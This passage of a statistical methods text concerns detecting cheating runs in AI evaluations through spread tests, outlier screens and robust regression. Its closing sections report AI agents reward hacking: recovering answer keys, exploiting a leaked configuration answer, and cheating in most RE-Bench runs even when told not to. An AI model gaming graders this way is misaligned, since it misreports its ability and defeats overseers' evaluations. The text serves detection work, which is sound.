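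### A spread that the scores cannot inflate

If an evaluation consists of separate questions that a run passes or fails, the auditor can calculate a maximum for the ordinary spread without using the spread of the batch. Suppose a run passes question *j* with probability $p_j$, independently of its other answers. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so the variance of the result is $p_j(1-p_j)$. The run's score is the average over *N* questions, and the variances of independent results add up. If *p* is the average of the $p_j$, the variance of the score is

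$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j(1-p_j)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j-p)^2\le\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

The variance equals the ceiling *p*(1−*p*)/*N* when all questions are equally difficult and is lower when their difficulty differs. The ceiling also holds for questions with partial credit between 0 and 1, but not for open-ended measures such as how many times faster an agent made a program.

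Suppose the ten runs each answered 500 questions. Their average score is 64.3%, so the ceiling is 0.643 × 0.357 / 500, or 4.59 when scores are in percentage points. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with the 6.0 observed. To test the difference, the auditor divides the sum of squared deviations by the ceiling:

$$X^2=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})/N}.$$

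If all ten runs came from the same process and had the maximum variance, $X^2$ would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, so it would average about 9 and exceed 16.9 only about 5% of the time. The squared deviations in the example add up to 324.1, so $X^2$ is about 71. The batch is far more spread out than ten runs of the same process should be, even though neither anomalous run has a large z-score.

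This excess-spread test doesn't identify the runs responsible. To find them, the auditor can measure each run's distance from the median in units of the square root of the ceiling. With a median of 62%, one unit is 2.17 points, so the runs that scored 75 and 76 lie 6.0 and 6.5 units away. Anomalous runs can hardly inflate this unit, because *p*(1−*p*) is never more than 0.25, which limits the unit to 2.24 points with 500 questions.

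The ceiling is little use for a short evaluation. The ten runs' excess would be significant only if the evaluation had at least 120 questions. The 23 LiveMCPBench runs answered 95 questions each and have an $X^2$ of 28.7, below the 5% limit of 33.9 on 22 degrees of freedom, so their spread is compatible with chance.

Even for a long evaluation, the ceiling can be well above the real variance. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on almost 80% of the problems. Those problems contribute little or nothing to the variation between runs. For a fixed set of problems, a confidence interval based on *p*(1−*p*) was typically 1.96 times as wide as it should have been, so the real variance was only about a quarter of the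 ceiling. In ten runs of such an evaluation, the variance would have to reach about seven times its usual level before $X^2$ exceeded 16.9.

An auditor who has the result for each question can use a tighter limit. Let $\hat{p}_j$ be the share of the *n* runs that passed question *j*. Then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{n}{n-1}\,\hat{p}_j(1-\hat{p}_j)$$

estimates the variance that independent questions would produce, given their actual difficulties. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by this estimate gives Cochran's Q, a test from 1950 that uses the same chi-square limit. Two cheating runs do raise the estimate, but only slightly. Suppose both passed the same extra questions, which every ordinary run failed. In the ten-run example the corresponding standard deviation would rise from 1.2 to about 1.4 points, and Q would be nearly 170. The estimate counts disagreements one question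 at a time, so it doesn't grow when the extra passes all fall in the same two runs. The standard deviation of the total scores does.

### When questions share a fault

The ceiling depends on the assumption that a run's answers are independent, but a crashed tool or an overloaded server can make many questions fail together. If every question has the same variance and every pair of results in a run has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is multiplied by $1+(N-1)\rho$. With 500 questions, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance six times as large. Ten ordinary runs could then have an average $X^2$ of 54, more than three times the limit.

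Questions can also depend on one another by design, for example if several concern the same document. Suppose the 500 questions form 100 groups of five, and a run always passes or fails a whole group. Each run then has only 100 independent results, the ceiling is five times as high, and $X^2$ for the ten runs falls from 71 to 14.1. This is below 16.9, so the same scores would no longer show an excess. An auditor who knows of such groups should count groups instead of questions.

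A large $X^2$ therefore shows that something affected many answers in the same run, but that could be cheating, a fault or a harmless difference in conditions. Extra memory and processing power raised scores by 6 points in Anthropic's tests, so a batch that mixed runs with and without those extra resources could have excess spread even if there was no cheating.

Dependence between runs can have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues point out that their model requires independent runs, and that stored responses or changes in a provider's service would violate this. If a provider returned a stored answer to a repeated question, the runs would be more alike than independent runs, and the reduced spread could offset the spread added by an anomaly. They could not check for changes over time, because the providers processed the requests in an unknown order.

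### Comparing screens by their masking breakdown points

Laurie Davies and Ursula Gather extended the breakdown point from estimates to outlier screens in *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993). They count a value as an outlier if it is so far from the centre that an ordinary value would rarely fall there. A screen's masking breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that, in the worst arrangement, can stop it from flagging an arbitrarily large outlier. Its swamping breakdown point is the smallest share that can make it treat an ordinary value as an arbitrarily large outlier. For both, 50% is the highest value of practical interest.

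The ceilings on z-scores in the previous section give the masking breakdown points of the single-case screens. For the generalised ESD test, the masking breakdown point depends on *r*, the chosen maximum number of outliers. As *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) notes, the test always misses any outliers beyond this maximum, so *r* + 1 outliers are enough for one to go undetected.

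| Screen | Flagged in the ten-run example | Masking breakdown point, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grubbs's test, once or repeated | None | 8% |
| Three-standard-deviation rule | None | 10% |
| Leave-one-out score, cut-off 3 | None | 11% |
| Generalised ESD, *r* = 20% of the batch | 75 and 76 | 21% |
| Generalised ESD, *r* just under half the batch | 75 and 76 | 50% |
| Median and MAD, cut-off 3.5 | 75 and 76 | 50% |

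The figure for Grubbs's test approaches zero as the batch grows, because its threshold keeps rising. The binomial ceiling doesn't fit the definition exactly, since a pass rate can't be arbitrarily large, but a screen that combines the ceiling with the median also needs most of the runs to be ordinary. The excess-spread test doesn't need an ordinary majority, because eight cheating runs and two honest ones produce as much spread as two cheating runs and eight honest ones. However, it can't show which group cheated.

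The same principle applies when an auditor screens several measurements together, such as a run's score and its duration. Becker and Gather (1997) studied how the breakdown points of the underlying estimates affect masking in such data in *The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules*. Their paper *The Largest Nonidentifiable Outlier* summarises the result that estimates with high breakdown points protect a screen well against masking.

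Two screens with a masking breakdown point of 50% can differ greatly in how large an outlier they can miss. The worst arrangement for the generalised ESD test is a staircase, in which each outlier lies just inside the limit set by the scores below it. Suppose we add four anomalous runs, with scores of 66, 69, 73 and 79, to the eight ordinary runs of the example. The test removes 79 first, with a statistic of 2.38 against a limit of 2.412. The next three statistics are 2.28, 2.23 and 2.14, against limits of 2.355, 2.290 and 2.215. The test therefore flags none of the four, although the highest is almost 15 ordinary standard deviations above the ordinary mean.

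The median and MAD do better on this batch. The median is 62.5 and the scaled MAD is 2.97, so the runs that scored 73 and 79 have robust z-scores of 3.54 and 5.56. The screen flags both but misses the runs that scored 66 and 69. If the evaluation had 500 questions, the excess-spread statistic would be 84.5, above the limit of 19.7. The better performance of the median and MAD fits Davies and Gather's general finding that robust methods and tests of the ESD type can both reach the highest breakdown points, but robust methods perform better in the worst case.

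The worst case may be rare, however, and the ranking can change in more typical data. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* compared Rosner's test, a robust method from Davies and Gather, and its own new method on simulated data. All three found every outlier that was distant enough and rarely flagged ordinary values. But when many outliers lay just beyond the ordinary range, both older methods missed a large share of them, and the Davies–Gather method missed the most in samples of 50. A method with a high masking breakdown point can therefore still miss moderate anomalies, such as those caused by a leak that adds a few points to several runs.

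Screens that find more outliers may also flag more ordinary values. In *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, Schultze and Pawlitschko simulated samples of 20 and 50 lifetimes from an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. Among tests that worked inwards from the most extreme value, those using a scale based on the median found the largest share of outliers. However, when there were many outliers, inward tests could misclassify more than 15% of the ordinary values. Tests that worked outwards, as Rosner's does, misclassified at most 10%, with few exceptions.

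Schultze and Pawlitschko also applied eight screens to 15 measurements of how long an insulating fluid withstood a high voltage. Four screens flagged no values, and the other four flagged one, five, six and seven values. They suggest that the exponential distribution may be the wrong model for these data, in which case some of the flagged values may be ordinary.

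## What happens when scores are first adjusted by regression?

The screens described so far compare runs made under the same conditions. If some runs had more tokens, more computing power or easier tasks, their scores should differ even when nobody cheats. To remove this expected difference, an auditor may use regression to predict each run's score, then screen the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. But this gives anomalous runs a second way to hide one another, because they can pull the fitted line towards themselves.

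Suppose eight ordinary runs used 1, 2, ..., 8 million tokens, and each scored 50 points plus 2 for every million tokens. Their scores range from 52 to 66. Another ordinary run with 16 million tokens would score 82, which is 4.7 standard deviations above the mean of the eight, so a leave-one-out screen of the raw scores would wrongly flag it. The same screen would miss a run that scored 66 with only 1 million tokens, although that is 14 points above the score its token count predicts. Adjusting for tokens corrects both mistakes. The same applies to time limits, memory allowances and task difficulty.

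The adjustment is safest when the testers chose *x* in advance. The number of tokens an agent uses, by contrast, depends partly on what it does. If an agent spends millions of tokens searching for the grading code, the regression predicts a higher score for that run, which hides part of what the agent gained by cheating.

### Least squares, leverage and influence

The usual way to fit the line is least squares, which chooses the intercept *a* and slope *b* that minimise the sum of the squared residuals $e_i = y_i - a - bx_i$. With one explanatory variable the solution is

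$$b=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2},\qquad a=\bar{y}-b\bar{x}.$$

Leverage measures how strongly a run can pull the line:

$$h_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}.$$

A run's leverage, $h_i$, depends only on the explanatory values. If a run's score rises by one point, its own predicted score rises by $h_i$ points, so a run with a leverage near 1 pulls the fitted line almost to its own score. The leverages add up to *p*, the number of fitted coefficients (two for a straight line), so their average over *n* runs is *p*/*n*. Wisnowski (1999), in *Multiple Outliers in Linear Regression*, gives two or three times this average as the customary warning level.

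Because high-leverage runs pull the line towards themselves, they tend to have small residuals. The studentised residual corrects for this:

$$r_i=\frac{e_i}{s\sqrt{1-h_i}},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_i e_i^2.$$

A leave-one-out version, $t_i$, replaces *s* with the estimate from a fit without run *i*. It equals the error in predicting the run's score from a line fitted to the other runs, divided by the standard error of that prediction error. A common cut-off is 2.5.

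Cook's distance measures how far all the predicted scores move when the auditor deletes run *i*. It combines the residual with the leverage:

$$D_i=\frac{\sum_j(\hat{y}_j-\hat{y}_{j(-i)})^2}{p\,s^2}=\frac{r_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted score of run *j*. Values above about 1 suggest that a single run strongly influences the fit.

In Wisnowski's example from a pilot plant, mistyping a single explanatory value of 37 as 370 would lower the regression slope from 0.32 to 0.08. A token count in an auditor's log could contain the same kind of error. The diagnostics above usually catch such a point if there is only one.

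### Two runs that pull the line

We now add two anomalous runs to the eight ordinary ones. Each used 16 million tokens and scored 95, which is 13 points above the ordinary line. Least squares on all ten runs gives a slope of 2.94 instead of 2 and an intercept of 46.2 instead of 50.

| Run | Score | Residual | Leverage | Studentised residual | Leave-one-out version | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
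| Ordinary, *x* = 1 | 52 | 2.9 | 0.23 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary, *x* = 8 | 66 | −3.7 | 0.11 | −1.67 | −1.93 | 0.16 |
| Each anomalous run, *x* = 16 | 95 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

The anomalous runs have residuals of only 1.7 points, and the largest residual belongs to an honest run. No studentised residual reaches 2.5 and no Cook's distance comes near 1. The only hint is the anomalous runs' leverage of 0.43, slightly more than twice the average of 0.2, but an honest run with 16 million tokens would have the same leverage.

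If only one of the two anomalous runs were in the batch, its leverage would be 0.77 and its Cook's distance 11.5. The second run reduces both, because it keeps the regression line almost unchanged when the auditor deletes the first. Deleting one of the two changes the slope only from 2.94 to 2.83, while deleting both restores it to 2.

Repeatedly removing the run with the largest studentised residual makes the masking worse. This procedure would delete the honest runs at *x* = 8, 7, 6 and 5, in that order. As it did so, the residuals of the anomalous runs would shrink from 1.7 to 0.2, because fewer honest runs would remain to pull the fitted line away from them.

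She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, distinguish two ways in which the remaining outliers can mask a run that the auditor has left out. They can inflate the estimated scale, or they can bring the predicted score close to the run's actual score. In the earlier examples, where every run had the same predicted score, the masking came mostly from the inflated scale. Here it comes mostly from the shifted prediction. When the auditor leaves out one anomalous run, the other raises its predicted score from 82 to 92, so the error is 3.0 points instead of 13. Dividing this error by a standard error of 3.2 gives the 0.96 in the table. With the correct prediction and the same inflated standard error, the result would have been 4.1, above the cut-off.

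Applying a robust scale to least-squares residuals therefore does not solve the problem, because the line itself has to be fitted robustly. The ten residuals have a median of 0.5 and a scaled MAD of 2.1, so the anomalous runs have a robust z-score of 0.6, while the honest run at *x* = 8 has one of −2.0.

### Why Huber's method fails at high leverage

One long-established remedy limits the effect of large residuals. The statistician Peter Huber proposed minimising the sum of a loss that grows with the square of small residuals but only in proportion to large ones:

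$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases}e^2/2 & \text{if } |e|\le c,\\ c|e|-c^2/2 & \text{if } |e|>c.\end{cases}$$

This is an M-estimator, a method that replaces the squared residual with another loss function. Software fits it by repeated least squares, giving a weight of *c*/|*e*| to any run whose residual *e* exceeds *c* in absolute value. The method works well when anomalous runs have ordinary token counts but extreme scores.

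Huber regression does not protect against anomalous runs with high leverage. At the solution, the runs' pulls on the slope must balance, and each pull is the run's explanatory value multiplied by its residual, with residuals beyond ±*c* cut back to ±*c*. Because the explanatory value has no such limit, a run with a sufficiently extreme *x* can still outweigh the rest. Such a run may also never have a residual large enough to be cut back. With a usual choice of *c* (1.345 times the scaled MAD), the first round of weights in the example would leave both anomalous runs at full weight and reduce the weight of the honest run at *x* = 8 by a quarter.

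Lowering *c* doesn't help either. As *c* approaches zero, the method becomes least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of the absolute residuals. On the correct line, the two anomalous runs contribute 13 points each to this sum, 26 in total. A line through both of them and the honest run at *x* = 4 has a sum of only 17.3, which is the minimum. The method therefore fits this line, which has a slope of 3.08 and leaves both anomalous runs with residuals of zero.

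She and Owen show the same failure on a standard test dataset of 75 points with three explanatory variables, which Hawkins, Bradu and Kass constructed in 1984. The first 14 points have extreme explanatory values, but only the first ten are outliers. The other four follow the same relationship as the rest of the data. She and Owen prove that Huber's method is equivalent to giving each point its own shift parameter and penalising the sum of the shifts' absolute sizes. With this penalty, their algorithm identified the four good points as outliers and missed all ten real ones. Changing the strength of the penalty did not fix this.

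The algorithm alternates between fitting a line to the scores minus their current estimated shifts and updating each shift from the new residuals. The version equivalent to Huber's method reduces every large residual by a fixed amount before using it as the shift, so an outlier still influences the fit. A small change gives the alternative, which She and Owen call hard-IPOD. It uses the whole residual as the shift if the residual exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise, so an outlier beyond the threshold has no effect on the next fit. On the 1984 data, hard-IPOD identified exactly the ten real outliers and estimated their shifts as 9.7 to 10.8, when the true value was 10.

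### Fitting the line to a majority of runs

Least median of squares, which Peter Rousseeuw published in 1984, fits the line with the smallest median squared residual, so the worst-fitting runs have no influence on it. This line runs through the middle of the narrowest strip that contains about half of the runs. The standard algorithm draws two runs at random (or *p* runs, if the model has *p* coefficients), passes a line through them, and computes its median squared residual. It repeats this many times and keeps the line with the smallest median. The search succeeds if at least one draw contains only ordinary runs that represent the line well. In the ten-run example, 28 of the 45 pairs contain only ordinary runs, and each of them gives the line 50 + 2*x* with a median squared residual of zero.

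Least trimmed squares (LTS) instead minimises the sum of the *h* smallest squared residuals:

$$\min_{a,b}\sum_{i=1}^{h} e^2_{(i)},\qquad e^2_{(1)}\le e^2_{(2)}\le\dots\le e^2_{(n)}.$$

The number *h* is the coverage. Setting *h* to (*n* + *p* + 1)/2, rounded down, lets the fit tolerate the largest number of anomalous runs, with a breakdown point of about 50%. For ten runs and a straight line, *h* is 6.

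An exact solution requires the best fit among all groups of *h* runs. There are 210 groups of six in ten runs, but far too many in a large batch. The usual algorithm, Fast-LTS, therefore works as follows:

1. Draw a few runs at random and fit a line to them.
2. Find the *h* runs closest to that line.
3. Fit a least-squares line to those *h* runs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group stops changing. The sum of squares never increases.
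5. Start again from other random draws and keep the best result.

The random starts are essential because the algorithm can otherwise stop at the wrong line. If it starts from the least-squares line of the example, step 2 selects the runs at *x* = 3, 4, 5 and 6 and both anomalous runs. The line fitted to this group has a slope of 3.10, and the same six runs are closest to it, so the algorithm stops with a sum of squares of 6.2. If it starts from any two ordinary runs, it finds the correct line at once, with a sum of zero. Any group that includes both anomalous runs has a sum of at least 4.5, so LTS chooses the correct line. The eight ordinary runs then have residuals of zero, and the anomalous runs have residuals of 13.

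This result follows from the exact-fit property, as it is called in *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (Pitsoulis and Zioutas, 2018). If more than (*n* + *p* − 1)/2 points lie exactly on one line, LTS finds that line, provided the points do not coincide in a way that leaves it undetermined. In the example, the threshold is 5.5 and eight points lie on the line.

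Real scores do not lie exactly on a line, and a little noise can make LTS fail. Suppose the ordinary scores each move by one point, to 53, 53, 55, 59, 61, 61, 63 and 67. Least squares on these eight runs still gives 50 + 2*x*, but the runs at *x* = 2, 3, 4 and 5 now nearly line up with the two anomalous runs. A line with a slope of 3.03 fits these six runs with a sum of squared residuals of 1.1, while the best-fitting six ordinary runs have a sum of 4.3. LTS with a coverage of six therefore gives the wrong line, and so does least median of squares.

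With a coverage of eight, LTS recovers the correct line, because the eight ordinary runs have a sum of squared residuals of 8 and every group of eight that includes an anomalous run has a sum above 20. The anomalous runs then have residuals of 13, which is 11 times the ordinary runs' residual standard deviation of 1.15. A low coverage protects against more anomalous runs, but a few ordinary runs can then more easily line up with the anomalous ones by chance, especially in a small batch. An auditor can fit the line with several coverages and investigate if the results disagree.

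*Reliable Robust Regression Diagnostics* (Salini, Cerioli and colleagues, 2015) describes reweighted LTS, a common refinement, as a two-stage method. The first stage fits a line using the lowest coverage. The second fits ordinary least squares to all runs within 2.24 estimated standard deviations of that line, which recovers much of the precision lost by leaving out good runs. The second stage can't correct the first line if it has already followed the anomalous group.

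Like the median and MAD, all these methods need most of the runs to be ordinary, and even a low rate of errors in individual values can leave most runs with at least one error. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, calculate that if 1% of the values are wrong at random in a table with 102 columns, about 64% of the rows contain at least one error. The problem is much smaller for an auditor who adjusts for a few logged quantities, but each additional quantity is another chance for a logging error to corrupt an honest run's record.

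### MM-estimation

MM-estimation tries to combine the robustness of LTS with nearly the precision of least squares. It uses a loss function that stops growing, such as Tukey's bisquare:

$$\rho(u)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{u^2}{2}-\dfrac{u^4}{2c^2}+\dfrac{u^6}{6c^4} & \text{if } |u|\le c,\\[2mm] \dfrac{c^2}{6} & \text{if } |u|>c.\end{cases}$$

Beyond *c*, moving a run further from the line costs nothing more, so the run has no pull at all. The first stage, S-estimation, looks for the line whose residuals have the smallest robust scale σ, where σ solves

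$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho\!\left(\frac{e_i}{\sigma}\right)=K,$$

and the constants *K* and *c* give a breakdown point of 50%. The second stage keeps this scale fixed and starts from this line. It then improves the line by repeated weighted least squares with a larger *c*, so that ordinary runs with moderately large residuals count for more.

The second stage finds only the good solution nearest its starting point. In the example with noise, if it starts from the line that fits the ordinary runs, the anomalous runs are far beyond the cut-off and get no weight. If it starts from the line pulled toward the anomalous runs, those runs have small residuals and get nearly full weight, so the line barely moves. Pitsoulis and Zioutas also consider a good starting estimate the key to success for MM-estimation and similar methods.

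She and Owen's simulations show how much this can matter. Each dataset had 1,000 points and 15 explanatory variables. They moved some of the points to a single high-leverage position and shifted those points' responses by five standard deviations of the noise. The table gives the average percentage of outliers that each method missed in 100 simulations with the more extreme of two positions.

| Outliers among 1,000 points | MM-estimation | LTS | Hard-IPOD |
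|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 89.5% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 96.0% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

When outliers made up 20% of the data, MM-estimation and LTS missed nearly all of them, although both have breakdown points well above 20%. A proportion of outliers below the breakdown point can still move the fitted line by a limited amount, and a slight tilt from a high-leverage group is enough to hide a shift of five standard deviations.

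Hard-IPOD did much better, but it also flagged about 1% to 2% of the good points. But She and Owen designed both the method and the comparison, and hard-IPOD started from a robust fit that another method supplied. They caution that it may not correct a bad starting fit, and that the most robust starting methods become very slow when there are many explanatory variables.

### Robust distances

The anomalous runs in the example also stand out by their token counts, but the usual measures of unusual explanatory values can suffer from masking too. For several explanatory variables, the standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

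$$MD_i=\sqrt{(x_i-\bar{x})^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}(x_i-\bar{x})},$$

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the explanatory variables. With one variable, this is the ordinary z-score without its sign. It contains the same information as leverage, because $h_i = MD_i^2/(n-1)+1/n$. Several extreme runs inflate *C* and so reduce their own distances.

In 1990 Rousseeuw and Bert van Zomeren proposed calculating the distances from a robust centre and covariance instead. One way to get these is the minimum covariance determinant, which finds the group of about half the runs whose explanatory values are most tightly packed and uses that group's mean and covariance. With a single variable, the median and MAD can serve the same purpose. The token counts in the example have a median of 5.5 and a scaled MAD of 3.7. The anomalous runs' distance is 1.7 by the ordinary calculation and 2.8 by the robust one, and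 only the robust distance exceeds the usual one-variable cut-off of 2.24.

A large distance alone does not make a run anomalous. Rousseeuw and van Zomeren therefore plotted each point's residual from a robust line against its robust distance. SAS's *Diagnostic Plots for Robust Regression*, a guide for users of its statistical software, explains how to read the plot:

- A point with a large residual and a small distance is a vertical outlier, such as a run with an ordinary token count and an extreme score.
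- A point with a large distance and a small residual is a good leverage point, which makes the estimated slope more precise.
- A point with a large distance and a large residual is a bad leverage point.

An honest run that scored 82 with 16 million tokens would be a good leverage point, and the two runs that scored 95 are bad ones.

How a point is classified can depend on the regression method. SAS applies the plot to the stack loss data, 21 daily records from a plant that turned ammonia into nitric acid. With least median of squares, day 4 is a vertical outlier, days 1, 3 and 21 are bad leverage points, and day 2 is a good leverage point, though close to the boundary. With least trimmed squares, day 2 becomes a bad leverage point and day 13 a vertical outlier.

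Pitsoulis and Zioutas use robust distances to make the regression fit itself stricter. Several nearly identical points can each have low leverage even though the group has high leverage. Their method therefore calculates the leverage each point would have if it alone joined a clean group, and allows only a small residual if that leverage is high. In the example, measuring against the eight ordinary runs raises each anomalous run's leverage from 0.43 to 0.77. This rule can also remove good leverage points, so the method retests every removed point at the end and may restore it.

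A large robust distance also indicates that the predicted score is an extrapolation. No ordinary run in the example used more than 8 million tokens, so the prediction of 82 assumes that the line stays straight up to 16 million. Even if it does, uncertainty in the slope makes the prediction less precise that far out. In the version with noise, the anomalous runs are 11 residual standard deviations from the line, which is only 5.4 standard errors of the prediction. If the true relationship curves upwards, the runs could be ordinary. An auditor could check this by rerunning the evaluation with 16 million tokens and no access to leaked answers.

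### The forward search and group deletion

The forward search shows when the anomalous runs begin to change the regression line. As Salini and colleagues describe it, the search starts from a very robust fit, such as LTS, and selects a few runs with the smallest residuals. It fits a line to these runs by least squares, then selects the runs closest to that line, taking one more than before, and repeats until every run is included. A run can leave the group if others are closer to the new line.

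In the original example, the eight ordinary runs enter first. The two anomalous runs, still outside the group, then have residuals of 13. When one of them enters, the slope rises to 2.83 and the other's residual falls to 3.0. When both are in, their residuals are 1.7. The anomaly is obvious when the group contains eight runs but has disappeared when it contains ten, so the auditor has to look at the whole sequence. The method depends on starting with ordinary runs, since a search that began with the anomalous ones could keep them throughout.

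Group deletion is more direct. The auditor removes each possible group of a given size in turn and refits the line. In the example, deleting the two anomalous runs reduces the sum of squared residuals from 44.8 to zero, while deleting the next best pair, the honest runs at *x* = 7 and 8, reduces it only to 17.6. But the number of groups grows very quickly with group size. A batch of 100 runs contains 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion groups of ten, and the auditor does not usually know which size to try.

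One shortcut to estimate the effect of deleting several runs is to add up the effects of deleting each one separately. In the example, deleting either anomalous run alone lowers the slope by 0.11, so the shortcut gives 0.22 for the pair, but the true effect is 0.94. Huang and colleagues prove that as two similar points move ever further away together, the sum of their separate effects approaches zero, while the effect of deleting both generally does not.

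The greedy method, which refits the line after each deletion, works in the example if the auditor looks for runs that make the slope too steep. The first deletion lowers the slope from 2.94 to 2.83, and the second lowers it to 2. In one of the tests by Huang and colleagues, adding ten outliers to 1,000 other points changed the slope from about −1 to 0.52. Adding up each point's separate effect selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, while the greedy method selected exactly the ten outliers. The greedy method took 76 seconds with 75,000 points and 50 explanatory variables.

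Huang and colleagues could make the greedy method fail only with artificial data. They gave 1,000 ordinary points the same explanatory value and packed ten outliers tightly together at a different value. Deleting all ten outliers at once would have revealed them, but deleting any one appears to have less effect than deleting certain ordinary points, because the other nine keep the regression line almost unchanged.

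Evaluation data might resemble this artificial case more often than most data, because testers commonly use a few fixed token limits and a leaked answer key can give several runs nearly the same score. With a third identical anomalous run in the example, deleting one of the three would change the slope by 0.04, while deleting the honest run at *x* = 1 would change it by 0.08 in the other direction. A greedy search for the largest change in either direction would therefore delete an honest run first.

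### Why Gibbs sampling can miss a masked group

A Bayesian method can assign each run a probability of being anomalous. In a common model, ordinary scores vary around the line with standard deviation σ, and anomalous scores vary around the same line with a much larger standard deviation, *k*σ. Calculating the probabilities exactly would still require considering every possible group of anomalous runs, more than a trillion for 40 runs. Gibbs sampling approximates them by repeating three random draws: a value of σ, a label of ordinary or anomalous for each run given the current line, and a new line given the labels.

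In *Gibbs Sampling Will Fail in Outlier Problems with Strong Masking*, Justel and Peña (1996) tested this on four well-known kinds of regression data, starting 1,000 samplers from different random labels in each case.

| Data | Points | Outliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack loss | 21 | 4 | Found all four within 200 iterations |
| Hawkins, Bradu and Kass, artificial | 75 | 10 | Missed all ten after 30,000 iterations and flagged the four good leverage points |
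| Artificial data following a 1984 design by Rousseeuw | 50 | 20 | Missed all twenty after 30,000 iterations |
| Temperature and brightness of stars towards Cygnus | 47 | 4 giant stars | Missed all four after 10,000 iterations |

In the three failures, the sampler's estimated probabilities stabilized quickly but stayed wrong for thousands of iterations, so their stability was not evidence that they were correct.

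The cause is the same pull on the line. If the sampler starts with many of the outliers labelled as ordinary, the line passes close to them and their residuals are small. The probability that the next draw labels such a run as anomalous is then

$$\frac{\alpha f(u/k)}{\alpha f(u/k)+k(1-\alpha)f(u)},$$

where α is the assumed share of anomalous runs, *u* is the residual divided by σ, and *f* is the standard normal density. With α = 10% and *k* = 10, a run exactly on the line has a probability of only 1.1%. Relabelling one outlier is not enough, since the rest continue to hold the line. Justel and Peña calculate that if there are ten outliers, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of relabelling all of them in one draw is $10^{-20}$.

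They also tested a sample of 40 values from two overlapping groups, with 30% contamination and no explanatory variable. The sampler was slow but eventually reached the right answer, which suggests that leverage was the main obstacle in the regression data. A more flexible model of the outliers gave the same results on all four regression datasets. But the samplers for the two artificial datasets settled on the right answer very quickly when they started with all the real outliers labelled as anomalous. An auditor could take such starting labels from a robust fit, but the sampler would then depend on that fit having found the anomalous group.

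## Do suspicious runs come in clusters?

Masking needs at least two anomalous runs in the same batch. Audits from 2025 and 2026 show that cheating is concentrated in particular tasks and, less strongly, in particular models. If cheating were instead rare and independent across runs, most affected batches would contain only one cheating run, and a single-case screen would often be enough. On some tasks, most runs involve cheating, and even robust screens fail.

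### How a shared cause groups anomalous runs

Suppose that 1% of runs are anomalous and an auditor screens them in batches of 23. If the anomalies are independent, 21% of batches contain at least one, but only about one in nine of those contains two or more. Suppose instead that 2% of batches have a leak, and that each run in those batches has an even chance of using it. The overall rate is still 1%, but an affected batch contains 11 or 12 anomalous runs on average.

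More generally, let *q* be the probability that a run is anomalous, and let it vary between batches with mean $\bar q$. If one run in a batch is anomalous, the probability that another run in the same batch is anomalous too is

$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}=\bar q+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\bar q}.$$

This is 1% in the first case, where *q* doesn't vary, and 50% in the second.

A shared cause can be a loophole in a task, a leak in the environment or a habit of the model. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, found such a leak in its own tests, where agents discovered an answer that the testers had accidentally left in a configuration file. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an example of a habit from Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model tried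 to recover the answer key in 18 independent runs and succeeded in two.

Whether a cluster can mask itself also depends on which scores the auditor screens. A loophole in one of LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks changes a run's total by about one point at most, which is too little to stand out. To detect it, the auditor would have to screen the scores for that task alone, but if the task is pass/fail, those scores are all 0 or 1 and cannot contain an extreme value. Masking is therefore mainly a danger when a task has a graded score, such as a program's speed, or when one cause affects many tasks in the same run.

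### Low averages can hide heavily affected tasks

In 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measured reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's overall rates were 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a general set of tasks, and over 30% on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. An auditor who knew only the HCAST rate would badly underestimate the rate on RE-Bench.

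The rate on a single RE-Bench task can be higher still. *Reproducing METR’s RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project from an AI safety course, ran OpenAI's o3 model ten times on a task about speeding up a training program. An AI judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. The sample is small, but it implies with 95% confidence that the true rate in that setup was at least 74%.

METR also tried changing the instructions. In the results that Rogero reprints, the model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and it rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Two other wordings reduced it to 70%. In early 2026, METR found a similar rate in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks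 from an early version of MirrorCode, another evaluation.

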